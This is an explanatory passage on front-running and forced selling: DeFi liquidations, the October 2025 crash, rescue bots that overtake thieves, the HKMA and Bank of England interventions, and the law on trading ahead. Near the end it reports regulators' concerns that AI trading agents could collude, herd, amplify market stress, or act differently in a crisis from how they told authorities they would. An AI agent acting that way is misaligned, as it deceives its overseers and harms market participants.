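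Many liquidators pay with flash loans, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. If they can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing. Lehar and Parlour conclude that a shortage of capital never constrains arbitrage in these markets. But a flash loan doesn't help a bot hold the collateral it buys, because the bot must sell at once to repay. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's terms, the loan adds no capacity to absorb a forced sale.

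Borrowers lose too. Qin (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, found that the rules rewarded liquidators well but sold more discounted collateral than necessary. Since every loan's liquidation threshold is public, traders can calculate how far the price must fall to force a sale. Lehar and Parlour report signs of strategic behaviour by liquidators, though these don't prove that anyone pushed prices down to trigger liquidations.

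### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, the largest one-day total on record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

Researchers have not settled how much of the fall came from forced sales triggering other forced sales. Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, so Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, could estimate the loop gain there, which is the further fall that forced sales cause as a fraction of the fall that triggered them. One method multiplies the price impact of each dollar of forced sales by the number of dollars that a given price fall forces traders to sell. The result peaked at just under 0.2, at which a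 10 per cent fall would grow to only about 12.5 per cent.

A second method compares the forced sales that reached the order book in the first half hour ($644 million) with those that reached it over almost 16 hours ($733 million). The ratio of 1.14 implies a loop gain of 0.12. This method may miss the fastest feedback because it counts all forced sales in the first half hour as the initial shock, and programs can set off further liquidations within seconds.

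Hyperliquid also kept much of the selling off its order book. A backstop fund absorbed just under 63 per cent of the forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher loop gain on exchanges without such a fund, but measured only Hyperliquid. Falling prices on one exchange also cause liquidations on others, so the loop gain of the whole market could have been much higher.

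*Autodeleveraging* (2025) reports that the liquidations exhausted insurance funds and that several exchanges began closing the positions of traders who were making money. Hyperliquid closed $2.05 billion of positions this way, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). This method avoids selling into a falling market, but it can hurt traders who had sold short on one exchange to protect coins they held on another. Once they lose that protection, they may sell the coins.

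Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of the crash to the size of the shock, the number of liquidation thresholds in the price's path and the disappearance of buyers. The study doesn't show whether anyone sold ahead of the forced sales. Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), tested for a standard warning sign, a slowing in how quickly the price recovers from small disturbances. This slowing increased significantly before the crash in only 4 of 39 versions of the test.

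### Overtaking a thief

Thieves often exploit a mistake in a smart contract to drain its money. If the thief sends the transaction through the public queue, a bot can copy it, replace the thief's account with its own and pay to go first. The thief's transaction then takes nothing because the money is already gone, and the bot's owner can return it.

Qin and colleagues built APE, a system that copies pending transactions automatically. It runs a transaction on a private copy of the blockchain, traces where the money goes, and replaces the parts that would stop someone else from collecting it. This took 0.07 seconds on average, at a time when Ethereum produced a block about every 13 seconds. In tests on a year of records from Ethereum and a second blockchain, APE could have overtaken 35 known attacks worth $74 million.

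APE can copy a transaction without interpreting it, so it can also take the profits of honest traders. Over the same year it could have made $192 million in total, more than 60 per cent of it from transactions other than the known attacks. Whether APE protects anyone depends on what its owner does with the money.

In *Your Exploit is Mine*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe STING, a system designed purely for defence. Given a suspected theft, STING traces the thief's earlier transactions and the contracts they set up, then builds a version of the attack that sends the money to the rescuer. It countered 54 of 62 past attacks. An ordinary front-running bot countered 12, because many thieves had protected their transactions against simple copying. But Zhang and colleagues assume that another program has already spotted the theft in the public queue, and that thieves don't develop new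 protections in response.

On 20 January 2026, a thief tried to take 1,299 ether, worth about $4.1 million, from the trading platform Makina. A block builder, a firm that assembles blocks for others to approve, got ahead of the thief and received 1,023 ether. By 22 January, it had returned about 920 ether and kept a 10 per cent bounty, according to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026).

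While the builder held the money, it was unclear whether Makina's users would get it back. *Explosive truth behind crypto bots that front-run thieves to “save” funds*, an article from those two days, noted that the builder could have demanded a larger reward or kept all the money. The bounty followed the terms of Safe Harbor, a scheme from the security group SEAL. Platforms that join authorise rescuers in advance, set the reward and normally require the money back within 72 hours. SEAL created the scheme partly because would-be rescuers feared prosecution for unauthorised computer access.

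Some rescues are accidental. In 2023, a trading bot overtook thieves who were attacking the exchange Curve, and the bot's owner returned $5.4 million, though Fortune (2023) suggested that the interception might have been luck. In April 2025, the same owner's bot intercepted a user's transaction rather than a thief's on the lending platform Morpho. Zhou (2025) explains in *Morpho App Incident* that a faulty update had exposed the user's money. The bot's owner returned the money and received a bounty.

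Rescues work because the theft is plainly wrong, the records show whose money it was, and the rescuer can send it back. Before acting, the bot can also calculate exactly how much the theft would take. Forced sales in ordinary markets have none of these features. A fund that sells to meet a margin call is doing nothing wrong, nobody knows beforehand who will lose from the price fall, and a trader who sells first can't later make up the difference to everyone who sold at a worse price.

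### Hiding orders from the bots

Traders can avoid the public queue by sending orders privately to block builders. The share of Ethereum exchange trades that appeared in the public queue fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to below 20 per cent by mid-2026. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwich trades against private orders in that period, far fewer than against public ones, and concluded that a single operator ran all seven bots responsible. These bots had less information. In the public queue, a bot's two trades were usually directly before and after the victim's, but with private orders a median of 58 other transactions came between the bot's purchase and the victim's trade.

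Private orders can still leak because some services show them to selected traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards and pay part of their profit to the user. About 63 per cent of the victims' orders had passed through at least one such auction. Two of the services hide different details, but a bot could match their data to recover information that neither revealed alone. Heimbach and colleagues suspect that this happened but can't prove it. In 62 per cent of the cases they tested, no profitable trade was available after the victim's, so showing the order to bidders exposed the user to risk with no prospect of a payment.

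The network also discards some blocks that arrive late, after everyone has read the private orders in them. Bots later sandwiched 2,875 such orders. If an order had also reached the public queue by then, competition raised fees to 76 per cent of the bots' gross profit, and the median sandwich earned one cent. Otherwise, fees were 11 per cent of gross profit and the median sandwich earned $37. Competition among sandwich bots mostly moves their profit to block producers, unlike competition among anticipators in the 100-share example, which could help the seller.

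Other blockchains have tried different protections:

- **Solana** sends orders only to the computers due to produce the next blocks. After an outside service stopped showing some of these orders to bots, and investors withdrew support from suspect block producers, sandwiches no longer clustered in particular producers' blocks. Bots still made about 20,000 a day, mostly by spreading their trades over several blocks.
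- **Tron** processes orders in the order they arrive, which removes the advantage of paying more but rewards speed. Bots still carried out 38,567 sandwiches, probably by winning races to the block producer.
- **Base** hides its queue, but three accounts there made almost the same trade every two minutes, more than 230 times. One bot placed its trades around theirs without needing to see the orders, and made money on about half its attempts.
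- **Arbitrum** has a hidden queue much like Base's, and Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots there. But orders that start on Ethereum are public before they reach Arbitrum, after an average delay of 798 seconds. As *SoK* (2026) reports, researchers have used such delays to carry out sandwiches on test networks.

An encrypted queue would keep each order unreadable until the blockchain had fixed its place, so bots and block producers could not see it in time to overtake it. Wallets and trading apps could still leak orders before encryption, and traders with regular habits would still be predictable. Prices would also take longer to reflect new orders, and users could lose some of the payments they now receive from auctions. Alternatively, bots could run inside sealed hardware, where they could trade after an order without passing its details to anyone outside.

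Private and encrypted queues also hide thefts from STING and APE, which work only if they can read the thief's transaction while it is waiting. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) describes a system that could sometimes act without seeing that transaction, because it analyzes the contracts that thieves put on the blockchain before they attack. It has to guess the missing details, and it would have nothing to analyze if a thief set up the contract and attacked in a single hidden transaction.

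## Could an agent or authority steady a market by trading first?

Unlike the owner of a rescue bot on a blockchain, anyone who tries to steady an ordinary market has to risk money without knowing how far prices would otherwise fall.

An agent or authority can sell into an overpriced market, which lowers the peak and makes the later fall smaller. This works best while the price is still rising. Once investors have borrowed against the higher price, the same sales can trigger the margin calls they were meant to prevent. The seller also has to be right about the asset's value, and a short seller who acts too early loses money while the price keeps rising.

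Another approach is to buy ahead of expected forced sales. Suppose a share trades at 100, leveraged funds must sell if it falls to 95, and bad news is about to reduce its value by 6. If an agent first buys enough to lift the price to 102, the news will lower it only to 96, and the funds won't have to sell. But the share is now worth only 94, and if the agent sells straight away, the price will fall below 95. The purchase helps only if the agent can hold the shares until the funds have reduced their borrowing.

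The agent can also promise to buy if prices fall. If traders believe the promise, the agent may need to buy little, because those who would have sold for fear of other people's sales can wait. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example of a panic, three traders failed only because everyone expected them to. But traders will believe the promise only if the agent has enough money to keep it, and the promise may encourage them to borrow more.

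### How much one buyer can absorb

Forced trades multiply a shock by 1 ÷ (1 − g), where g is the loop gain. Suppose a share starts at $100. Every $1 fall makes leveraged holders sell 1 million shares, and every million shares sold lowers the price by 50 cents. Each $1 fall therefore causes a further fall of 50 cents, so the loop gain is 0.5, and bad news that would lower the price by $4 on its own lowers it by $8.

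| What agents do for each $1 fall | Loop gain | Total fall | Forced sales by leveraged holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | $8.00 | 8 million shares |
| Buy half a million shares | 0.25 | $5.33 | 5.33 million shares |
| Sell half a million shares ahead of the holders | 0.75 | $16.00 | 16 million shares |

Buying half of the forced sales reduces the price fall by $2.67. Selling ahead of them, at the same number of shares for each dollar the price falls, adds $8, three times as much. A real buyer might achieve less. If halving the forced sales cut their price impact by only 40 per cent, as Zhao estimates for Korea, the loop gain would drop to 0.3 and the price would fall by $5.71.

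The buying agent buys 2.67 million shares at an average price of $95.33, or $254 million in total. If the effect of the forced sales fades, the price recovers to $96. The agent then makes about $1.8 million if it can sell without moving the price.

Now suppose the agent put up only $30 million of its own money and borrowed the rest. A second piece of bad news arrives that again lowers the price by $4 directly, and nobody will lend the agent more money. The loop gain therefore returns to 0.5, and the price falls by a total of $8 to $86.67. The agent has about $7 million of its own money left, and its lender demands repayment. Selling its shares lowers the price by $1.33 directly, and the forced sales this triggers double that drop to $2.67, so the price ends at $84.

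Two shocks of $4 would also have taken the price to $84 without the agent's trades. The agent delayed part of the fall and lost about $27 million. If these were the only two possibilities, a purely profit-seeking agent would buy only when it estimated the chance of the second shock at below about 6 per cent.

The outcome is worse if others relied on the agent. Suppose they borrowed more because they expected it to buy, and that this raised the loop gain in the agent's absence to 0.6. Once the agent has sold out, the two shocks lower the price by $20 instead of $16.

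### Hong Kong in 1998

Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar. When traders sell large amounts of Hong Kong dollars, local interest rates rise, which makes it expensive to borrow the currency to short it. This defence worked in October 1997, when the overnight rate briefly reached almost 300 per cent.

Speculators learned from it. Norman Chan, who ran the government's later operation, describes their new strategy in the first of two Hong Kong Monetary Authority articles titled *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). Before attacking the currency again in August 1998, they sold shares and share-index futures short, expecting to profit when the defence of the currency raised interest rates and pushed share prices down. They had also borrowed an estimated HK$30 billion in advance, so the higher rates would barely hurt them.

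On 14 August, the HKMA began buying shares and index futures. Over ten trading days it spent HK$118 billion, about 18 per cent of the assets in the government's Exchange Fund, on shares in the 33 companies in the Hang Seng Index. To reduce the risk of front-running, it never discussed its strategy with its brokers and sent them each order only when it wanted to trade. On the last day, HK$79 billion of shares changed hands, and the HKMA was almost the only buyer. The index closed at 7,830, up 18 per cent from when the operation began. The HKMA believed the speculators had been aiming for 4,000.

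The speculators didn't leave at once, and more than 100,000 index futures contracts were still open at the start of September. But Russia's debt default on 17 August had caused heavy losses for many hedge funds. Their banks withdrew credit, and by the end of October most of the speculators had closed their positions in Hong Kong.

The HKMA defended the operation by arguing that markets might overshoot without it. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) was more sceptical, noting that the market had already fallen by more than half after a bubble burst, and that what some people call "trading" others call "manipulation". If the bubble had left shares overpriced, some of the fall that the HKMA resisted may have been justified.

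The government then had to sell without causing another fall. By some estimates, it owned about a third of the shares in circulation in those companies. In the second HKMA article, Chan explains that selling on a fixed timetable could have added to the pressure in a falling market, while a flexible timetable would have left traders unsure which shares the government would sell next.

The HKMA put the shares into an index fund instead. It sold HK$33.3 billion of the fund's units to the public in November 1999, then let traders buy more each quarter at the day's average share price. By late 2002, total proceeds had reached HK$140.4 billion, more than the shares had cost, and the government still held HK$51.3 billion of the shares.

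### The Bank of England in 2022

Many British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy UK government bonds (gilts) partly with borrowed money. On 23 September 2022, the government announced tax cuts and more borrowing, and gilt prices plunged. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. The LDI funds faced margin calls, and the pension schemes couldn't send them cash quickly enough, so the funds had to sell gilts, which lowered prices further.

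Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described reports that the funds might soon have to sell at least another £50 billion of long-term gilts. That market normally traded about £12 billion a day.

On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October, for a total of up to £65 billion. It normally prefers to lend in a crisis, because borrowers then keep the risk of the assets they own. But these funds needed to reduce their borrowing, so a loan wouldn't have helped them.

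*Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Bank tried to help forced sellers without replacing the market. The Bank set a minimum discount to the market price and rejected offers that didn't meet it. Funds that had to sell accepted the discount, while others stayed away or had their offers refused. The Bank kept the minimum secret before each auction so that sellers would compete, but published the results afterwards.

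The deadline also gave funds a reason to reduce their borrowing quickly, and they sold more after the Bank's governor confirmed on 11 October that it would not be extended. Without a fixed end date, some traders might have tried to keep the Bank buying for longer.

The promise seemed to work before the Bank had bought much. City AM's *Bank of England averts market spiral, but pressure remains* reported in early October that the Bank had bought only about £3.5 billion of gilts, yet yields were below their peak. By the deadline it had bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of the maximum it first announced. It then sold the gilts in response to buyers' requests rather than on a fixed schedule, finishing on 12 January (Bank of England, 2023).

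Holding the gilts for much longer could have interfered with the Bank's control of inflation. In a model described in Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024), a very long-lasting intervention would have required interest rates to be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher to offset its effect on prices.

The Bank could create the pounds it needed, so unlike the agent in the example, it could not run out of money partway through. It could still have lost public money if gilts had kept falling.

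### How traders anticipate a stabiliser

A buyer with limited money can attract the selling it hopes to prevent. Paul Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) models such a buyer as a government that fixes its exchange rate while printing money to cover a budget deficit. People exchange the extra money for foreign currency, which gradually drains the government's reserves.

Suppose the reserves are $10 billion and fall by $1 billion a month. Without an attack, they would last ten months. Once they run out, the currency will start losing value, and people will want to hold $3 billion less of it. Anyone still waiting to exchange that money when the reserves run out would suffer a sudden loss, so everyone tries to exchange it earlier. The attack comes after seven months, when $3 billion is left, and uses up the reserves at once. If traders attacked sooner, the currency would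 rise when the government stopped defending it, and they would lose money.

So the rush can start while the reserves still look adequate. Publishing the size of the reserves may reassure people if the reserves are large, but it also helps traders work out when to attack.

The collapse of TerraUSD in May 2022 shows how quickly a private reserve can run out. TerraUSD was a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar. Holders could exchange it for a dollar's worth of a second coin, Luna, which the system created as needed. A foundation linked to the coin had also built a reserve of about 80,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $3 billion, to defend TerraUSD's price. But more than $18 billion of TerraUSD was in circulation, and bitcoin was falling too, so the reserve lost value just when the foundation needed it. The foundation spent almost all the bitcoin within days and had 313 left by 16 May, when TerraUSD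 was worth less than 20 cents.

In Krugman's model, the defender's reserves drain more slowly than Terra's did, and Terra's system failed partly because exchanging TerraUSD put large amounts of new Luna on the market. But in both cases, holders had a reason to sell before the defender's reserves ran out.

An earlier rescue had made TerraUSD look safer than it was. According to the SEC, a trading firm secretly helped restore the coin's price when it slipped in May 2021, and the company behind the coin then credited its algorithm with the recovery. In 2024, a New York jury found the company and its founder liable for fraud.

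In *China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (2022), Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong model a market in which random traders move prices, while other investors have short horizons and may be too cautious to trade against them. Without intervention, volatility can grow until the market breaks down. A government can prevent this by trading against the random traders, but its own mistakes also move prices. Its intervention also affects what investors pay attention to, even if it can't run out of money.

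Each investor must choose whether to study the asset or the government. If the government trades heavily enough, investors can profit more from predicting its next mistake than from learning what the asset is worth. Each choice becomes more attractive as more investors make it. In the extreme case, they all study the government, and prices become less volatile but contain less information about the asset's value. An automated stabiliser that followed a fixed pattern could have the same effect, because other programs would profit from learning the pattern.

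### Why success is hard to verify

An observer who sees only prices may be unable to tell a successful intervention from an unnecessary one. In the share example, the price falls by $5.33 when the news is worth $4 and a buyer absorbs half of the forced sales. It would fall by the same amount if the news were worth $5.33 and there were no forced sellers, in which case the buyer wouldn't be needed.

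Profits don't prove that an intervention steadied the market either. The HKMA called its gains "a welcome vindication" in *The wicked month of August* (2000), but allowed that they might have been luck. The gains show that the HKMA bought at a low price, but not that the price would otherwise have kept falling. SCMP's *Take the praise for boldness* called the campaign successful but asked whether the financial secretary, Donald Tsang, had needed to intervene. Tsang claimed that the stock market could otherwise have collapsed and interest rates could have risen to 50 per cent.

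Both official cases also coincided with other events that could explain the recovery. Russia's default weakened the speculators attacking Hong Kong's markets. In Britain, the prime minister dismissed the finance minister on the day the gilt purchases ended, and his successor dropped most of the tax cuts three days later. Yields soon returned to their pre-intervention level, but the policy change may have mattered more than the purchases.

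One comparison in the British records suggests that the Bank's purchases made a difference. Until 11 October, the Bank bought only conventional gilts, although LDI funds were mostly selling index-linked ones, whose payments rise with inflation. By 10 October, index-linked gilts had almost no buyers. The Bank began buying these gilts the next day, and the funds could sell again. But index-linked gilts always have fewer buyers, and the Bank's earlier purchases had indirectly supported them too, because dealers had been buying index-linked gilts from the funds and selling conventional ones to the Bank.

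The owner of a learning agent can't reward it for preventing a crash without estimating what would have happened if it had done nothing. For small, frequent price falls, the owner could have the agent intervene in a random half of them and compare the results. Serious crashes are too rare for that, and few authorities would agree to do nothing during one for an experiment. The agent would have to learn about serious crashes in a simulator, and its training would apply to real ones only to the extent that the simulated traders behaved like real traders.

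### Proposals for markets with AI agents

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI trading over the past two years. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave an early warning in *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), his two main worries were that complex models behave unpredictably, and that agents told only to maximise profit might collude or destabilise markets. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets then, though herding was a possible danger. By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

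The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that agents could amplify market stress even if each one did what its owner intended. The committee still considered agents' use limited in the most important financial functions. In a survey published in October, 46 per cent of responding firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial businesses generally, so they don't show how many of the agents trade.

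Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that such agents could make crises faster and more severe. In their model, each trader decides whether to stay in the market or run. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. Human traders who try to run succeed with probability p, while AI agents always succeed. If m is the fraction of traders that are AI agents, a crisis happens when the fraction of traders the system can afford to lose is below:

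threshold = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

Suppose c is half of b and p is 0.6. With only human traders, the threshold is 0.3, so a system that can survive 35 per cent of traders running is safe. If half the traders are AI agents, their speed gives everyone a stronger incentive to leave first, so the threshold rises to 0.4 and the same system fails.

This result follows from the assumption that AI agents can always exit the market, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate the numbers from market data. They also expect agents to absorb small shocks well, so markets might be calmer on most days but have worse crises.

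Since a central bank committee might take too long to respond, one proposal is to create facilities that lend or buy automatically when prices fall by a set amount, under a rule published in advance. If agents knew that the central bank would stop a fall at 10 per cent, they would have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays off only after a fall of 15 per cent. The rule would also give agents information they can't get from past data, because officials often keep their plans vague and may not know how they would respond.

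The Bank of England took almost the opposite approach in 2022, when it hid its minimum discount to discourage gaming. An automatic rule also can't distinguish forced sellers from well-informed ones. Suppose a central bank buys a share at $90 after a fall from $100. If panic caused the fall and the share is still worth $100, the central bank stands to gain $10. If bad news has reduced the share's value to $80, it loses $10 on every share, and informed traders will sell it as many as they can. Lending against the shares instead of buying them would leave more of this risk with their owners, but it wouldn't help those who had to reduce their debts.

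An authority could combine the two approaches by announcing the trigger but keeping the exact price secret, though this would give agents a less certain floor. Or it could cap how much each seller can offer, though this might leave the largest forced sellers without enough help. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that authorities build their own AI systems and link them to those of private firms, so that they can ask how the firms' agents would respond before announcing an intervention. Firms would need a reason to reveal their strategies, and an agent may act differently in a crisis from how it said it would.

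In *Agents of change*, a June speech, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability raised the possibility of including public policy aims in private agents' objectives, so that the agents could do some of the stabilising themselves (Breeden, 2026). The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying herding by AI agents in simulated markets, and Breeden said this work could explore the idea.

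Such an objective would cost money. In the share example, the buying agent would lose $3.9 million on average if the second shock had a 20 per cent chance of occurring. Its owner would have to accept that loss or receive payment for it. The objective would also need to specify whether the agent should aim for low volatility or prices near fundamental value, since the two can conflict.

Breeden also asked whether markets need kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for one.

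A switch that stopped only AI agents could reduce or deepen a price fall, depending on whether the agents were selling or buying. In the share example, stopping the agents that sell ahead would lower the loop gain from 0.75 to 0.5 and halve the fall from $16 to $8. Stopping the agent that buys would raise the loop gain from 0.25 to 0.5 and increase the fall from $5.33 to $8. Regulators would need to know which agents were buying before using the switch. Stopping all trading would not require that knowledge, but it could set off a rush to sell before the halt, as in China in 2016.

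## Is it legal for an automated agent to trade ahead for a good purpose?

Suppose a share trades at $50, and a stockbroker's agent predicts at noon that leveraged holders will have to sell heavily before the close. It bases this prediction partly on a client's order to sell 200,000 shares that afternoon. The agent sells 20,000 shares short for the broker's own account, planning to buy them back when the selling is heaviest so that the price falls less steeply.

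In the United States, the European Union and Britain, it is probably illegal for an agent to trade ahead using a client's confidential order. The same trade would normally be legal if the agent had based its prediction on public data alone. An intention to calm the market makes little difference in either case.

### When the agent has seen client orders

FINRA's Rule 5270 bans trading ahead of a block order, generally one for at least 10,000 shares, with no exception for good motives. The ban applies whether or not the broker makes money. It also covers options and other derivatives closely tied to the share, so the agent couldn't avoid it by betting against the share through them.

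The ban still applies when the client's order is split into small pieces, if the full order could move the market. Knowledge of the order counts as private until the whole order is complete and publicly reported. An agent that back-runs a client's unfinished order can therefore break the rule too.

A broker may trade ahead of a client's order if it can show that the order did not influence the trade, for example because an information barrier hid the order from the people trading. This is hard to show for an agent that combines thousands of inputs. The broker could rerun the agent without the order to see whether it would have traded anyway, but keeping the order out of the agent's data from the start would be stronger evidence.

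A broker may also trade ahead to help carry out the client's order. The client must consent, and the broker must minimise any harm to the client and not put its own interests first. A client can consent by not objecting to a clear letter. Some firms also publish standing notices, such as GTS's *FINRA Rule 5270 Disclosure*, which warns clients that the firm may rely on the rule's exceptions.

In the 100-share example, early selling helped the client only when more than half of its price impact faded before the client sold. A broker that expected the impact to fade that much could ask for permission to sell early, but softening the fall for everyone else would not be a valid reason for selling early.

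FINRA also punishes brokers who share information about upcoming block trades. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker whose customers placed 111 orders ahead of block trades after receiving such information. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders, and eleven institutional clients lost about $71,000. FINRA suspended the broker for 18 months.

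FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*, last amended in December 2025, separately protects smaller orders. If the agent sells 500 shares for the broker at $50.02 while a client's order to sell 500 shares at $50 or better is waiting, the broker must immediately sell the client's 500 shares at $50.02 or better.

Once a broker has explained this in writing, institutions and clients with large orders get the protection only if they ask for it. A separate trading desk may also trade freely if it can't see the client orders. A single agent that worked for both this desk and the one handling client orders would remove that separation.

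Trading ahead of a client's order can also be fraud. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), someone who secretly trades on confidential information defrauds the person who entrusted them with it. A broker that told its client beforehand that it would trade ahead would not deceive the client, though it could still breach other duties.

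These rules protect the relationship between brokers and clients, not the price, so none of them stops an agent that uses only public data, such as one that calculates a leveraged fund's next trade from its published assets.

### When the agent means to move the price

An agent that uses only public data can still break the law against market manipulation. Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act makes it illegal to push a price up or down through a series of trades in order to get others to buy or sell.

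An agent that sells because it expects forced sales, then buys during them, isn't trading to induce others to buy or sell. An agent that sells early to frighten leveraged holders into reducing their borrowing while the market is calm might prevent a crash, but it would still be lowering the price to make others sell. An agent that buys to reassure holders, so that they don't sell, seems to fall outside the law's wording unless it also hopes to attract other buyers.

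Section 9(a)(6) bans trades meant to peg, fix or stabilise a security's price, but only if they break the SEC's rules. PolicyRisk's 2026 copy of the law has the same wording. The SEC's rule on stabilising, Rule 104 of Regulation M, covers only offerings, in which a company or large shareholder sells securities to investors. Outside an offering, section 9(a)(6) therefore doesn't seem to stop an agent from trying to steady a price, but the section gives no protection against a claim under section 9(a)(2) or Rule 10b-5.

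Even during an offering, the SEC allows very little trading to steady prices. Banks handling the sale may buy shares to slow a price fall, but not to raise the price. They must notify the exchange first and let independent buyers at the same price go ahead of them. *Stabilizing and other activities in connection with an offering*, the text of Rule 104 that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, also limits what they can pay. If investors bought the shares at $20, the last independent trade was at $19.50, and nobody is now offering to sell for less, a bank can start bidding at up to $19.50. Regulation M defines stabilising as bidding or buying, so the agent's short sale wouldn't qualify.

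When the SEC revised these rules in 1996, it argued that manipulation stops markets from working as "an independent pricing mechanism". That concern also applies to a well-meaning agent, because a price the agent holds up partly reflects its own estimate of the share's value.

Section 9 also lets the SEC restrict a trading practice in shares when markets are extremely volatile, if it first determines that the practice has contributed significantly to such volatility in the past and is reasonably certain to do so again. The SEC could use this power against predatory selling, but it would need better evidence than Zhao's evidence from Korea, which doesn't show who traded.

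A central bank has more freedom, partly because it usually buys government bonds. Section 9(a) doesn't apply to US government bonds, so anyone can try to steady their price without violating that section, although Rule 10b-5 still bans fraud. The Act also exempts federal departments and agencies acting in their official role, unless a provision names them.

### European and British rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats a client's pending order as inside information if it is precise, not public and likely to move the price significantly. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Trading on such an order is insider dealing, though a broker may still carry out the order. Since 2024, the EU's definition has also covered pending orders that people know about because they manage a fund or a firm's own account. Estimates based on public data don't normally count as inside information.

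The European definition of manipulation depends more on how trades affect the market than section 9(a)(2) does. It includes trades likely to send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level. An agent that sold early and bought back later would not usually do either, but an agent that kept buying to hold a share at $50 might. As a defense, its owner would have to show that the trades had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator had already accepted. EU regulators have mainly accepted contracts under which a broker supplies liquidity in a company's shares.

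Both versions exempt stabilisation around an offering. For newly listed shares, it can last up to 30 days, and the buyer can't pay more than the offering price.

Governments and central banks are exempt when they pursue monetary, exchange-rate or public-debt policy. The EU's exemption also covers people acting on behalf of a government agency, so a private firm's agent could make a trade for the government that would be legally risky for the firm to make on its own initiative.

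The exemption doesn't list financial stability as a separate purpose. A central bank that bought ordinary shares only to stop a crash might have to connect the purchases to one of the listed policies. Hong Kong could have done this more easily than most in 1998, because its share purchases helped to defend the currency.

### Pre-hedging

Dealers in currency and bond markets often pre-hedge, which means they trade before a client's transaction is final to limit their own risk. Suppose a client agrees to buy 100 units of a currency from a dealer at the 3 pm market price. The price starts at 100, and each unit the dealer buys raises it by 0.1.

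| When the dealer buys | Price at 3 pm | Client pays | Dealer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 pm | 100 | 10,000 | −500 |
| All 100 units just before 3 pm | 110 | 11,000 | 500 |
| 50 early and 50 just before 3 pm; half the early impact fades | 107.5 | 10,750 | 375 |
| 50 early and 50 just before 3 pm; all the early impact fades | 105 | 10,500 | 250 |

A dealer that had to wait until after 3 pm to buy would lose 500, so it would charge a fee or refuse the deal. If it can buy before 3 pm, the client does better when the dealer starts early, provided some of the early price impact fades. But the dealer earns more by buying everything at the last minute.

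Cao and Vasconcelos (2022), of the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, defend pre-hedging in *Alleged market manipulation and the pre-hedging of large trades*. They argue that it can spread a large trade over more time and help the dealer learn how much the market can absorb, which may lead to a better price for the client. They also explain that dealers prefer to trade close to the pricing time because a dealer that hedges hours earlier can lose money if the market moves in between.

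Those late trades also tend to move the price against the client, and they can look like manipulation to outsiders. According to Cao and Vasconcelos, regulators check whether the dealer traded more than the deal required, whether it tried to limit its price impact, and what it had told its clients.

IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators, published its final report on pre-hedging in November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, IOSCO defines pre-hedging as a dealer trading on its own account, before the client has agreed to the terms, to manage the risk of the expected transaction and with the intention of benefiting the client. An agent that traded to protect the wider market would not meet this definition.

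IOSCO recommends that dealers tell clients about pre-hedging, seek their consent in advance, let them withdraw it, and keep records. Dealers should also consider whether having to reverse their trades if the client's transaction never happens could disrupt the market. This matters when a client asks several dealers for quotes, because all of them might pre-hedge but only one will win the deal.

The recommendations are not binding, and each country can decide whether to adopt them. Caroline Pham, then acting chairman of the CFTC, welcomed the report and called pre-hedging "a well-established risk management practice" (Pham (2025), in *Statement By Acting CFTC Chairman Caroline D. Pham On IOSCO Pre-Hedging Report*). But The Full FX's *The Last Look…* objected that a dealer's intent to benefit the client is very difficult to prove or disprove, and *Will Iosco’s guidance solve pre-hedging puzzle?*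 reported that investors doubted whether asking for consent would settle their concerns.

The best-known prosecution involved Mark Johnson, HSBC's head of currency trading. In 2011, the oil company Cairn Energy agreed to buy 2.25 billion pounds from HSBC, for about $3.5 billion, at the 3 pm benchmark rate. HSBC bought more than half of the pounds in the six minutes before 3 pm, when the pound reached its highest price of the day. HSBC's traders had also bought extra pounds beforehand, which they sold to others just after 3 pm. The bank made about $7 million in total.

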